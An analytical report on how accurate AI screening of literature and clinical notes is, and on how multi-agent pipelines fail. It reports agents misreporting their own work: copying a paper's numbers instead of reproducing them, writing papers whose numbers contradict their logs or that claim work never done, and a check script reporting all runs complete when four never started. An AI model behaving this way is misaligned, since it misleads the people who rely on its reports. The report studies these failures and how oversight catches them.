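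Auditors that rerun experiments also make mistakes. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a case in which the organisers of a reproduction project said a paper's result was wrong, then withdrew the claim because their comparison had used different units of time. It also cites a study in which agents with access to the paper they were checking sometimes copied its numbers when missing files prevented them from reproducing the results. An auditor that does this appears to confirm a result it never tested, so reviewers also need the auditor's log.

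## Measured accuracy of AI filters in literature and patient records

A guideline group deciding how much of a rejected set to check needs to know roughly how often filters drop relevant items. Researchers estimate this by comparing a filter's decisions with a reference set of decisions that they treat as correct. The reference set usually comes from people who did the same task earlier, and those people make mistakes too.

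### otto-SR against pairs of human screeners

otto-SR is a workflow built on language models that screens articles for systematic reviews, extracts their data and assesses their risk of bias. In the May 2026 version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, its developers report testing the screening on 32,357 citations from five reviews. Their reference was the set of studies that the original reviewers had included after reading the full texts.

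| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| Pairs of graduate-level researchers | 81.7% | 98.1% |

At these rates, otto-SR would keep 58 of the 60 relevant abstracts in the guideline example, and the human pair would keep 49. Each would also keep about 200 irrelevant abstracts.

A new pair of screeners can disagree with the original reviewers without being careless, which may explain why the human figure looks low. Eligibility criteria leave room for interpretation, and the original team may have settled borderline cases in unrecorded discussions. Hamilton, Mckenzie and colleagues note in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* that several studies have challenged the common belief that such reviews are inherently replicable.

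The developers then used otto-SR to reproduce and update the main analyses in 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews health evidence. The searches returned 146,276 citations. otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of 0 studies per review, with an interquartile range of 0 to 0.25. If the quartiles were calculated in the usual way, nine reviews lost no studies and three lost at least one each. The median doesn't show how many studies those three lost.

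otto-SR also found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviews had 64. Some of the 50 extra studies may be too recent for the original reviewers to have found, but any that they overlooked are a warning about the first test. If the reviewers behind the five reference reviews missed studies too, the test counted otto-SR's correct finds as false alarms. It also counted a study that both had missed as a correct exclusion.

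The results depend partly on human work, because two people reviewed every discrepancy. Cao's 2026 conference abstract of the same name describes the Cochrane project as two days of processing that replaced about 12 work-years, and calls the performance "superhuman". The preprint's current abstract uses the phrase "high performance" and notes that people verified the outputs used in the new analyses.

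The developers have also narrowed the scope. The abstract of the first version, which Price (2025) reproduced in *Research Article (preprint)*, describes a workflow from the initial search to the analysis. The current version tests screening, extraction and risk of bias. A relevant study that the search misses doesn't count as a screening error.

Outsiders have had little chance to repeat the test. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the tool uses GPT-4.1 for screening, and as of 2026 its developers had not released it publicly. A librarian who wanted to assess it in July 2025 had no access.

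### Newer models are not always more sensitive

The GPT-5 Pro series is newer than GPT-4.1 but also missed relevant papers. In *The Systematic Assessment of GPT 5 versus Expert reviewers (SAGE) study*, Pietrancosta, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on five of their own reviews, using simple prompt templates that a non-specialist could write. Its sensitivity was 80% for abstracts and 46% for full texts. The search queries it wrote captured 85% of the relevant references.

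Pietrancosta and colleagues tested each step separately, starting from the human authors' data. If the same rates held in a guideline pipeline where each step used the previous step's output, the search would find 51 of the 60 relevant papers, abstract screening would keep about 41 of those, and about 19 would remain after the full-text stage.

Pietrancosta and colleagues think that simple prompts may explain part of the weak screening. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* provides some support for this. After researchers repeatedly refined their prompts to avoid missing studies, two older models, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached a sensitivity of at least 90% for titles and abstracts in all five reviews tested. A third, Qwen 2.5, ranged from 77% to 89%. These reviews differed from those in the GPT-5 study, so better prompts may not fully explain the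 better results. The numbers are also small. One review had only 20 eligible studies, so each miss lowered its sensitivity by five percentage points.

### Nine screenings of the same records

In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) screened the same 1,131 titles and abstracts in nine ways, which makes the results easier to compare. A scoping review maps the research on a broad topic, in this case how people interpret each other's gaze. The criteria were hard to apply because a study can track eye movements without examining how anyone interprets them.

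The review lead screened all 1,131 records, and four trained assistants split the same set among themselves for a second screening. Figalová and colleagues then ran seven AI screenings. In some, they gave the model files of about 100 records, each in a separate conversation, and in others they uploaded all the records at once. They later identified 316 eligible records by reading full texts.

| Workflow | Records kept (of 1,131) | Eligible records found (of 316) |
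|---|---|---|
| Review lead | 42.2% | 82.9% |
| Four assistants | 45.0% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4, files of 100, first run | 43.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4, files of 100, second run | 45.0% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4, groups of 10 | 44.5% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4, all at once | 34.6% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3, files of 100 | 63.1% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3, all at once | 59.0% | 66.1% |
| Gemini 3.1, files of 100 | 56.7% | 83.9% |

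GPT-5.4 did about as well as the human reviewers when it received the records in files of 100, but missed a third of the eligible records when it received them all at once. The study didn't vary one factor at a time, so it doesn't prove that file size caused the difference. Still, a guideline group that tests a model in one setup can't assume that the result holds in another.

The two runs of GPT-5.4 on files of 100 used the same instructions and found almost the same number of eligible records, 261 and 262. But they disagreed on 94 records, including 29 eligible ones, of which 14 were found only by the first run and 15 only by the second. Rerunning a filter can therefore recover one missing trial and lose another with no change in the measured sensitivity. *Evaluating the Methodological Quality of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Systematic Reviews*, a protocol for a larger study, specifies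 five runs of each model on every task to measure this variation.

It is tempting to treat agreement between runs as a sign that little is missing. Ecologists use a similar idea to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They tag one catch, release it and count the tagged fish in a second catch. For the two GPT-5.4 runs, which had 247 eligible records in common, the calculation gives

261 × 262 / 247 ≈ 277

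Together, the two runs found 276 eligible records and missed at least 40, but by this estimate they missed only one. The method assumes that each run finds records independently, whereas two runs of the same model tend to overlook the same ones.

The two human workflows overlapped less. Together they found 310 of the 316 records, or 98%, and kept 57% of the full set for further reading. The review lead and the first GPT-5.4 run together found 307 and left almost the same amount to read. The assistants had spent 27 hours screening, while the model run took perhaps 12 to 24 minutes of someone's attention. For a group with only one human screener, adding a model as a second screener looks worthwhile, at least based on this review.

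### Records missing from the count

All the percentages in the right-hand column depend on the 316 eligible records, and Figalová and colleagues warn that this set is probably incomplete. They looked for a record's full text only if at least one of four workflows had kept it: the two human workflows, the first GPT-5.4 run on files of 100, and the Gemini 3 run on files of 100. As a result, nobody read 209 records in full, and the researchers could not obtain the texts of another 63.

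The 316 eligible records don't include any that all four workflows missed, so those misses don't lower any workflow's score. A later GPT-5.4 run kept 13 of the 209 rejected records. The researchers reread those 13 abstracts and judged 11 clearly irrelevant, but the other two should have gone on to full-text reading. If 20 of the 209 were eligible, the first GPT-5.4 run would have found 77.7% of the eligible records instead of 82.6%. The review lead had also removed 4,160 records by title alone before the comparison began, and the study didn't check those decisions.

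The method favours the four workflows that helped to build the reference, because an eligible record that only a later run found would not count. It may favour the review lead most, since the lead also decided which full texts were eligible. Seven eligible records were each found in only one of the nine screenings, always by a human workflow. This is weak evidence that people can find records that models can't, because the count excluded any record that only one of the later AI runs had kept.

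### An audit of 207 rejected records

Reading a random sample of the rejected records avoids much of this problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review in software research, shows how to do it. The review covers AI-written test oracles, the parts of software tests that decide whether a program's output is correct. Its search returned 2,245 unique records. Claude Opus 4.8 read each title and abstract, with instructions to keep anything it couldn't confidently exclude. It kept 178 records and rejected 2,067, giving a reason code for each rejection.

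Two researchers then screened all 178 kept records and a random 10% sample of the rejected ones, 207 in total, drawn in proportion across the reason codes. They worked separately and did not see the model's decisions. After they had settled their disagreements, the results were as follows:

| | People kept | People excluded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model kept | 114 | 64 | 178 |
| Model rejected (sample) | 1 | 206 | 207 |

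The one error gives a false omission rate of 0.48% (95% confidence interval 0.01% to 2.66%). At that rate, the 1,860 rejected records that nobody reread would include about nine more misses, but there could be as many as 50 at the upper limit of the interval.

The review reports a sensitivity of 99.1% because the model kept 114 of the 115 records that people judged relevant. This figure is misleading for the whole search because it includes every kept record but only a tenth of the rejected ones. Adding the nine misses projected among the remaining rejected records gives 114 of 124, or about 92%. If there were 50 additional misses instead of nine, the sensitivity would be 69%.

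The count of one error also depends on how the two researchers settled disagreements. They excluded a record if one voted "maybe" and the other "exclude", and the published agreement figures imply that this happened 29 times. If even one of those records was in the rejected sample, a more cautious rule would have doubled the estimated number of misses.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* also considers whether the missing records would have changed its findings. Slightly under half of the records that reached full-text assessment were eligible, so nine missed records would mean about four missing studies. If those studies were distributed like the included ones, they would not change the main rankings. The most fragile finding is that 42 of the 83 included studies use oracles that need no written specification. If all four missing studies relied on a specification, those 42 would no longer be a majority.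 At the upper limit of 50 missed records, the review would lack about 24 studies, which could change the findings much more.

A medical review could copy this method directly. The researchers published the decision on every record, so readers can look up any decision they doubt.

### A smaller audit of patient summaries

*CT Ventricular Volume Reference Percentile Curves Using Automated nnU-Net Segmentation*, which used two prompts to exclude patients with dementia or structural brain disease, included a similar but much smaller audit. The researchers read 100 of the clinical summaries, drawing 25 from those the first prompt had ruled out, 25 from those the second had ruled out and 50 from those the model had marked as positive. They report a sensitivity of 96%, as the model had marked 43 of the 45 summaries they judged positive.

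Both misses were among the 25 summaries that the first prompt had ruled out, an error rate of 8%. That prompt ruled out nearly 193,000 summaries in all. If the 25 were typical, it missed about 15,000 positive summaries, while the pipeline marked at most 8,442 as positive. The pipeline's sensitivity would then be about 32%.

A sample of 25 is too small to estimate the error rate precisely, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 26%. Even 1% would mean about 1,900 missed summaries and a sensitivity of around 80%. The reported 96% is higher because half the sample came from the small group of summaries the model marked as positive.

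### Five agents that look for cognitive decline

Mass General Brigham researchers published results in January 2026 for a system that finds cognitive decline in patients' notes. *Building a Digital Clinical Team* (2026), by the hospital's Clinical Augmented Intelligence (CLAI) group, describes the system's five agents. A specialist agent reads the notes and decides whether they show a cognitive concern. One improver agent studies the cases it missed, and another studies its false alarms. Two summariser agents turn their suggestions into a new prompt, which the specialist uses to read the notes again. The loop ends when the results reach a target or stop improving.

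The agents rewrite the prompt without human help, but they rely on labels supplied by people to identify wrong answers. The data came from 3,338 notes on 200 patients, according to *An Agentic AI Workflow for Detecting Cognitive Concerns in Real-world Data* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier version of the system.

The researchers refined the prompt on a set of cases balanced between patients with and without cognitive concerns, then tested it on another set in which 33% had a concern, which they describe as the real-world rate. Sensitivity fell from 91% on the refinement set to 62% on the test set, where specificity was 98%.

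CLAI attributes the fall in sensitivity to the change in prevalence, the share of patients who have a concern, but that can't be the whole explanation. Sensitivity is calculated only from patients who have a concern, so adding patients without one doesn't change it. The patients with concerns must have been harder to recognise in the second set, or the prompt must have fitted the first set too closely.

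There is some evidence of the second problem. The researchers also had experts write and refine prompts by hand. On the refinement set, the agents' prompt had an F1 score of 0.93 and the experts' had 0.87, and CLAI says on its page that the agents outperform human prompt engineering. On the test set, however, the experts' prompt scored higher, at 0.81 to the agents' 0.74, according to HealthDay's *AI model can screen for cognitive impairment from clinical notes* (2026). With so few patients, the test-set gap could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to prefer the agents' prompt for accuracy.

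Prevalence does affect how far a clinician can trust each result. Suppose a hospital runs the system on 10,000 patients and its sensitivity and specificity stay at 62% and 98%:

| | 33% have a concern | 5% have a concern |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 2,046 | 310 |
| Wrongly flagged | 134 | 190 |
| Missed | 1,254 | 190 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 94% | 62% |
| False omission rate | 16% | 2% |

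CLAI says that clinicians can trust the system when it flags a concern. That is reasonable in the first column, but almost four in ten flags in the second are wrong. The false omission rate is much lower in the second column, even though the system misses the same share of affected patients.

### When the experts sided with the agents

An independent expert re-examined the cases where the system and the human reviewers had disagreed, and sided with the system in 58% of them. In the test set, the system appeared to have missed 16 patients, but the expert judged its reasoning appropriate for seven of them.

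A sensitivity of 62% with 16 misses implies about 42 patients with a concern, of whom the system found 26. Removing the seven disputed cases leaves 35 and raises the sensitivity to 74%. But the expert looked only at disagreements. If the system and the human reviewers had both overlooked a patient's symptoms, the case counted as a correct negative and was not rechecked. Rechecking only disagreements can therefore lower the system's error count but never raise it. The otto-SR developers' review of discrepancies has the same weakness.

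According to Fierce Healthcare's *Study*, the human reviewers had the patients' complete medical records, while the system had only the notes. The system could therefore reason well from the notes and still miss a patient whose problem appeared elsewhere in the record. Given the expert's verdict, those seven cases don't count as errors in judging the model, but some may still be errors for a hospital that wants to find patients.

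Among the remaining errors, the system often missed concerns that appeared only in a list of problems, with no description in the text, and it failed to recognise some clinical signs. Its misses may therefore be concentrated among patients whose doctors write brief notes. An overall sensitivity of 62% would not show this, so a hospital would have to measure sensitivity separately for these patients.

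### Autonomy in writing prompts and in care

Mass General Brigham's system refines its prompt autonomously, but it doesn't diagnose or treat anyone. In *How a multi-agent AI system can help identify cognitive decline*, researcher Lidia Moura told TechTarget that it is a "big cast-net screening tool" for finding people who need a formal assessment. Hossein Estiri, another researcher, said people must make the clinical decisions and that the system is "not a finished product".

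Clinicians would make those decisions only for the patients the system flags. The system misses 38% of patients with a concern, and clinicians would have no new reason to look at them or at anyone else it doesn't flag. The missed concerns would be found only if somebody noticed them during ordinary care.

A sensitivity of 62% is also low for a tool meant to find as many relevant cases as possible. *Large Language Model–Based Identification of Subjective Cognitive Decline in Electronic Health Records* describes a system that favors sensitivity instead. A small, inexpensive model reads short sections of the notes and copies out any passage that mentions a cognitive concern. The researchers tuned its prompt to exclude only clear negatives and used a larger model in a second stage. This design uses more computation, but false alarms from the first stage need not reach a clinician. CLAI suggests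 adjusting its system's decision threshold and giving missed cases more weight, which would also favor sensitivity.

### Effects on conclusions and patients

Sensitivity gives every missed item the same weight, but some matter far more than others. A filter that keeps 59 of 60 relevant trials has a sensitivity of 98%, but if the missing trial is larger than the other 59 combined, a guideline based on the results may reach the wrong conclusion. A filter that misses six tiny trials has a lower sensitivity, 90%, but could leave the guideline's recommendation unchanged.

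otto-SR's Cochrane reviews are some of the few with evidence on this point. After people had checked its output, the new analyses made a result statistically significant in two of the 12 reviews and removed significance in one. The added studies and newly extracted data therefore affected a quarter of the reviews by this measure. It is a crude one, since a small change in an estimate can cross the threshold for significance without giving a doctor any reason to treat patients differently.

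Much less is known about how the system affects patients. Mass General Brigham's researchers point out that new Alzheimer's drugs work best early in the disease, so a patient whom the system misses could lose valuable time. But most hospitals would not search these notes at all without the system, so finding 62% of the patients might be an improvement. Accuracy figures can't show whether a flag leads to an earlier diagnosis or better treatment. To find out, researchers would have to give formal cognitive tests to samples of flagged and unflagged patients, then follow their care and compare it with that of similar patients in clinics without the system.

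## What large collections of agent logs show

To learn how agents reached a wrong answer, researchers read many logs and count what goes wrong between input and output, because accuracy studies can't show this.

### Ten failures in panels of medical agents

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) audits six systems in which several agents discuss a medical question and settle on one answer. Some systems give the agents specialist roles, such as radiologist or surgeon, and have a coordinating agent combine their opinions. In others, all the agents act as general doctors who debate or vote.

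The researchers began with 3,600 logs. A language model read 720 of them and labelled the errors it found, and two clinical experts condensed the labels into a list of ten failures. When experts read another 360 logs, the list covered every failure they found.

In the main study, MedAgentAudit, an auditor agent that took no part in the discussions read them at fixed points and marked which failures had occurred. The study covered 14,400 cases, with each of the six systems answering 600 test questions using each of four language models.

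| Failure | Share of cases | Flags that experts confirmed (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents repeat their first view without rechecking the evidence | 98.42% | 17 |
| An agent with a specialist role gives only generic reasoning | 42.73% | 12 |
| The deciding agent defers to a named role | 28.76% | 13 |
| The assigned roles don't suit the question | 22.71% | 19 |
| The deciding agent changes its view between rounds without new information | 18.53% | 16 |
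| An agent reports an observation that the case doesn't support | 16.63% | 13 |
| Agents leave a conflict unresolved | 9.33% | 14 |
| The decision ignores incompatible reasons for the same answer | 5.48% | 17 |
| A wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 5.11% | 14 |
| An agent ignores the image or other required input | 4.59% | 17 |

The rates for unsuitable roles and changed views cover only the cases in which those failures were possible.

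### How the experts checked the auditor

The last column comes from a test on 400 steps in the logs. For each of the ten kinds of failure, Zhu and colleagues picked 20 steps that the auditor had flagged and 20 that it had not. Three medical experts judged each step without knowing whether it had been flagged, and the majority view counted as correct. The experts rejected 48 of the 200 flags and found six failures among the 200 unflagged steps. The auditor's average sensitivity across the ten kinds was 0.965, its specificity 0.808 and its F1 score 0.845.

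As in the small audit of patient summaries, the sensitivity is overstated because half of the sample came from flagged items. Suppose the auditor reads 1,000 steps and flags 100. At the rates the experts found in the sample, 76 of the flags would be right and the auditor would have missed 27 failures among the other 900 steps. Its sensitivity would then be 74%, and its specificity would rise to 97%.

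The rates in the table are also uncertain. The experts confirmed 13 of the 20 flags for deference to a named role, so the true rate may be closer to 19% than to 28.76%. This estimate is rough because the sample is small and the experts judged single steps, whereas the table counts whole cases.

Deference was also one of the failures the experts agreed on least. To identify it, they had to decide whether an agent that sided with "the radiologist" was swayed by the label or the argument, and its written reasons may not show which. Researchers could test this by swapping the role labels and rerunning the discussion.

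### What the rates mean

The 16.63% figure is the share of cases with an unsupported observation, not the share with wrong answers. The auditor looked for failures in the process, and a discussion can contain several and still end with the right answer. Agents repeated the first reading in nearly every case, so a clinician shouldn't treat agreement among five agents as five independent opinions, although repeating a correct reading does no harm in itself.

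Discussion had mixed effects on accuracy. On questions about research abstracts, GPT-5.2 scored 77% alone and 67% to 72% in the six systems. On radiology questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 69% alone and 72% to 79% in the systems. Each set had only 100 questions, so chance could explain some of these differences.

The 5.11% figure for overridden minorities is low partly because it includes all the cases in which the agents agreed from the start. In second and third rounds, the auditor found this failure in 17% to 19% of the steps where an agent combined the opinions or made the decision. In one case, an agent with a radiology role correctly identified enlarged ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces in the brain) on a scan, but the coordinating agent sided with two others that had called them normal. A clinician who received only the answer wouldn't know that any agent had disagreed.

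Deference to a named role rose from 35.30% when an agent first combined the opinions to 68.75% in the third round. Zhu and colleagues conclude that this bias strengthens as the discussion continues, but the first figure comes from 4,802 steps and the second from only 96. Several of the systems stop as soon as the agents agree, so the discussions that reached a third round were mostly those with persistent disagreement. The rise may therefore reflect harder questions rather than longer discussion.

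### From a misread label to a unanimous answer

One log shows how a small mistake can spread. The question was whether a pathology image showed the petrous part of the temporal bone, a dense region at the base of the skull. In the first round, an agent chose the correct option but described a white specimen label as a "surgical clamp", and so mistook a post-mortem specimen for an operation in progress.

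None of the agents corrected the description, and the later discussion built on it. By the end, all of them agreed on the wrong answer.

If the system had saved only the option each agent chose, the first round would have looked fine. The mistake was in the agent's description, and a reviewer could recognise it only by comparing the description with the image.

The cases in MedAgentAudit are multiple-choice test questions. The agents had no health records to search and couldn't order tests, so the study provides little evidence about how often a pipeline discards useful material. It also can't show whether these failures would harm patients, because nobody received treatment based on the answers.

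### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents in a team may also do less checking than they would alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

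No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to either miss too many patients or overspend. The test set had 100 patient records, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% of the sepsis cases meant treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each, and that alone comes to an average of $1,080 per patient across all 100.

In some runs, one agent did all the work, and in others, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. The teams' programs caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about five points or less with two of the weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. Testing an agent alone is therefore a poor way to predict how a team of the same agents will behave.

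A language model then read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. With Mythos Preview, the teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data. They were also less likely to notice that the program would harm patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did notice. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others.

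Across all five models, a single agent's program caught a share of sepsis cases 24 percentage points higher than a team's. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and attempted a fix, the difference fell to four points. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. The model that read the transcripts had access to the number of cases each program had missed, which may have affected its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

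The researchers also tried to close the gap between teams and single agents. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. The best method combined a safety document, written by the manager before the work began, with a safety lead who could change any file. With this method, teams performed about as well as single agents.

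Srinivasan and colleagues chose which teams received these changes, so the evidence that the changes work is stronger than the evidence about why they work. They tested only Claude models. Their results suggest that, in the guideline example, a critic agent at every stage might still miss that the pipeline as a whole loses trials. One agent or person would need to be responsible for the final set of studies and have the authority to reopen earlier stages.

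### Fifty hours at an X-ray beamline

Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, studied real laboratory work rather than short, artificial benchmark tasks. One scientist and a team of agents used a powerful X-ray source to map samples of tiny crystals, in three experiments that took more than 50 hours. A lead agent passed the scientist's requests to specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next measurement and plotted the results.

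The researchers kept every message between the participants. Language models then extracted ideas, decisions, findings and corrections from the transcripts. They linked each decision to the ideas and evidence behind it, and each correction to the original error and the repair. The transcripts also included changes that agents made with their editing tools, with the old and new text, the author and the time, so the models could trace an idea through a decision and a code change to a result. At least two of three AI verifiers had to approve each link.

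Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved more than one participant in making, noticing or fixing the error. The same participant did all three in only 7% to 13%. In one correction involving several participants, the scientist had asked for a minimum distance of 0.01 mm between measurements, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then noticed on a plot that the measurements were still 0.05 mm apart, and a specialist agent found and fixed the fault in the code.

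Someone who read only the logged settings would have seen nothing wrong. The same could happen in the guideline pipeline if the group lowered the screening threshold to 0.20 but the software kept using 0.30. A reviewer would notice only by checking the scores of the rejected abstracts.

Condensing the record during a run may have caused errors too. In the second experiment, the software shortened the lead agent's working context 21 times, compared with once or twice in the others. The specialist agents had to correct many of the lead agent's statements about their own programs. Luthra and colleagues suggest a connection, but three experiments are too few to confirm it.

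They also compared the AI labels with human judgements, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect:

| What the raters judged | Agreement between AI and human raters |
|---|---|
| Purpose of a message (60 messages) | Kappa of 0.44 and 0.48 with two people |
| Whether an event was operational or scientific (86 events) | Kappa of 0.65 with one person |
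| Whole chains of events | One person confirmed 62% to 86% |

The two people agreed with each other about the purpose of a message (kappa 0.47) no better than they agreed with the AI. The low figures therefore partly reflect the difficulty of the task, and the sample deliberately included hard messages. When the researchers counted only the chains that two models from another company had confirmed, the share of corrections involving several participants hardly changed, at 58% to 70%. The overall pattern is more reliable than any single chain, so a hospital investigating one patient's case would still have to check the chain by hand.

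The method can find only errors that somebody noticed, because an unnoticed error leaves no correction to trace. The transcripts also don't include what the scientist thought while looking at a plot, or anything said aloud in the room. Luthra and colleagues warn that the transcripts don't show the agents' internal reasoning either. The percentages come from one scientist at one laboratory, so they may not apply to a hospital team.

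### Papers that do not match their logs

Agents that work without a scientist watching often report results that their logs don't support. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine AI agents each wrote 15 papers on open problems in computational science. Scientists supplied the problems and the conditions a good paper had to meet. The agents had the rules in advance, including the rule that the numbers in a paper had to match a log entry.

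Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. In 85 papers, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. In 128, the required files or records were inadequate. Depending on the task, these included a plan saved before the evaluation began or a separate training log for each run.

A paper failed the check if it broke even one rule. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed, while six of the nine agents had no passing papers. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it may have graded its own work leniently. Still, these failure rates are a good reason to have software outside the agent save the record, because instructing agents to keep one was not enough.

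The researchers also read the logs of 64 agent runs themselves. In 58, the agent accepted the results of its own checks too easily. For instance, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of model at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every run had finished. The program took its list of runs from the schedule instead of the plan, so it reported "41/41" runs complete although four planned runs had never started.

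An expected-run list is therefore useful only if it comes from the approved plan. If the guideline pipeline built its list from the file that the screening agent received, the list would omit any abstracts lost between the search and that file, and the run count would still match the list.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Reading 64 logs by hand takes a long time, so researchers are developing software that identifies the agent and step responsible for a failure. The first benchmark for this, Who&When, appeared in 2025. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that software found the right step in 25.5% and 8.8% of the failed runs in the benchmark's two parts. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that in the part that used hand-built systems, GPT-4o identified the right agent in about 60% of runs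 but the right step in only 7%.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) report more recent results in *RecordRoute*. Their program learns from failed runs in which the faulty step is already known. It compares the wording of the steps within each run and ranks them by how likely they are to contain the error. Its accuracy depends heavily on where the errors came from:

| Benchmark | Source of the errors | Average steps or records per run | Right step ranked first |
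|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro | Researchers inserted them | 6 | 91% |
| CatchBench | Agents made them | 9 | 37% |
| TraceElephant | Agents made them | 27 | 27% |

On CatchBench, the right step was among the program's first three choices in 78% of runs, compared with 35% for random guessing. Such a shortlist could save a reviewer time even when the first choice is wrong.

The inserted errors are probably easier to find because of how researchers made them. *ReCast* (2026) explains that each failed run in Who&When Pro began as a successful one. The researchers inserted an error and kept the run only if the outcome changed from success to failure. This ensures that the labelled step caused the failure, but it may also leave recognisable signs. When Duan and colleagues masked the content words, their program still found 87% of the errors, so it hardly relied on what the agents were discussing.

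The program also works poorly on unfamiliar systems. When Duan and colleagues tested it on agent software that was not in its training data, it found the right step in 49% of runs. Always choosing the last step would have done just as well. A hospital would probably need labelled failures from its own pipeline before it could rely on such a tool. Duan and colleagues compared their program only with specialised software and three older open language models, so their results don't show how well the strongest current models would do.

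Some failures also have no single responsible step. Suppose a search agent saves a shortened abstract of a trial, the screening agent drops the trial because the abstract doesn't mention deaths, and a critic agent approves the decision. Any of the three agents could have prevented the loss. A benchmark that accepts only one step as the cause would mark the other two as wrong answers, although a guideline group might want to fix all three.

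The runs in these benchmarks are much shorter than a run of the guideline pipeline, which makes 10,000 screening decisions. Researchers also already knew that the benchmark runs had failed, whereas a missing trial can go unnoticed. The pipeline's log ends when the clinicians receive the summary, so investigators would have to check patients' charts to find out whether the summary led to worse treatment.

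## Where humans review the output, and how well they catch errors

A log can help investigators after a patient has received the wrong treatment, but someone has to notice the error earlier to prevent the harm. Developers have people review the output at fixed stages, when agents disagree, or before actions that are hard to undo. Some have reviewers read every output and use a score only to decide which to read first.

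### Fixed stages

Meta-pipe, the systematic review pipeline that Lin and Yeh describe, requires human decisions at five points. A person defines the question and the eligibility criteria, settles disagreements in screening, chooses the type of statistical analysis, rates the quality of the evidence and interprets the results.

The first of these stops can prevent many errors with very little work. If criterion 2 in the guideline example wrongly excluded trials that enrolled some teenagers, a clinician could correct one sentence before the agent applied it to 10,000 abstracts.

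Humans make no decisions at other stages, including removing duplicates, retrieving full texts and running the statistics. If the software fails to download a paper, nobody has to approve leaving it out, and the person who later rates the evidence sees only the studies that remain.

Human review at the screening stage can catch only some of the screening errors. The same model reads every abstract twice, and a person decides when the two readings disagree. An abstract that both readings wrongly exclude never reaches that person. Lin and Yeh point out that agreement between the readings measures how stable the model is and is not an independent check.

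People also review data that the software flags during extraction. Lin and Yeh have not calibrated the model's ratings of its own confidence, so a number it confidently copied from the wrong table could go unflagged. They describe the five stops as a way to build trust when the research question is new, not as a proven way to improve quality. A planned study is meant to test whether human oversight makes the pipeline more or less accurate.

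### Disagreement between agents

A person has much less to read if the pipeline sends them only the items its agents disagree on, as the screener in *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* does. This works best when the agents make different mistakes.

Suppose five agents screen the abstracts in the guideline example and each misses 10% of the relevant ones. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss a particular relevant abstract is

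0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or 0.001%. But if they share a blind spot, such as an outdated name for the disease that none of them recognises, they could all miss nearly the same 10%.

Most teams of agents are probably somewhere in between. The next table assumes that all five agents overlook some share of the 60 relevant abstracts for the same reason, and that their other errors are independent. Each agent still misses 10% overall.

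| Share that all five overlook for the same reason | Relevant abstracts in dispute, so a human reads them | Relevant abstracts that all five miss, so nobody reads them |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | Almost 0 |
| 2% | 20 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 14 | 3 |
| 10% | 0 | 6 |

The more errors the agents share, the less often they disagree. In the last row, they agree about every relevant abstract, so the human reads none of them. A guideline group could easily mistake this agreement for a sign of quality. Adding more agents that make the same errors wouldn't recover any of the six missed abstracts.

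The screener's developers tested it on 2,236 lung cancer trials, of which human reviewers had judged 213 eligible. All five agents in a team used the same model. The published sensitivities correspond to these average numbers of missed trials:

| Model | Missed by one agent | Missed by five agents with a human settling disputes | Trials the human read |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 89 | 16 | 150 |
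| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 1 | 44 |
| HopeAI's version of Gemma 4 | 13 | 6 | 25 |

These are good results for so little reading, but they depended heavily on the human. When a majority vote settled the disputes instead, the five Gemma agents missed 5.9% of the eligible trials, the same share as a single agent. If their errors had been independent, a majority would have missed only about 0.2%. The developers had given the agents different roles, such as strict regulator and permissive clinician, but this didn't make their errors independent. The follow-up questions between rounds may also have made their answers more alike.

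The developers then repeated a published review of colorectal cancer treatments. The agents unanimously included 14 of the 1,784 records and unanimously excluded 1,670. Two people read the 100 disputed records and found 24 eligible trials, so most of the eligible trials were among the records on which the agents disagreed.

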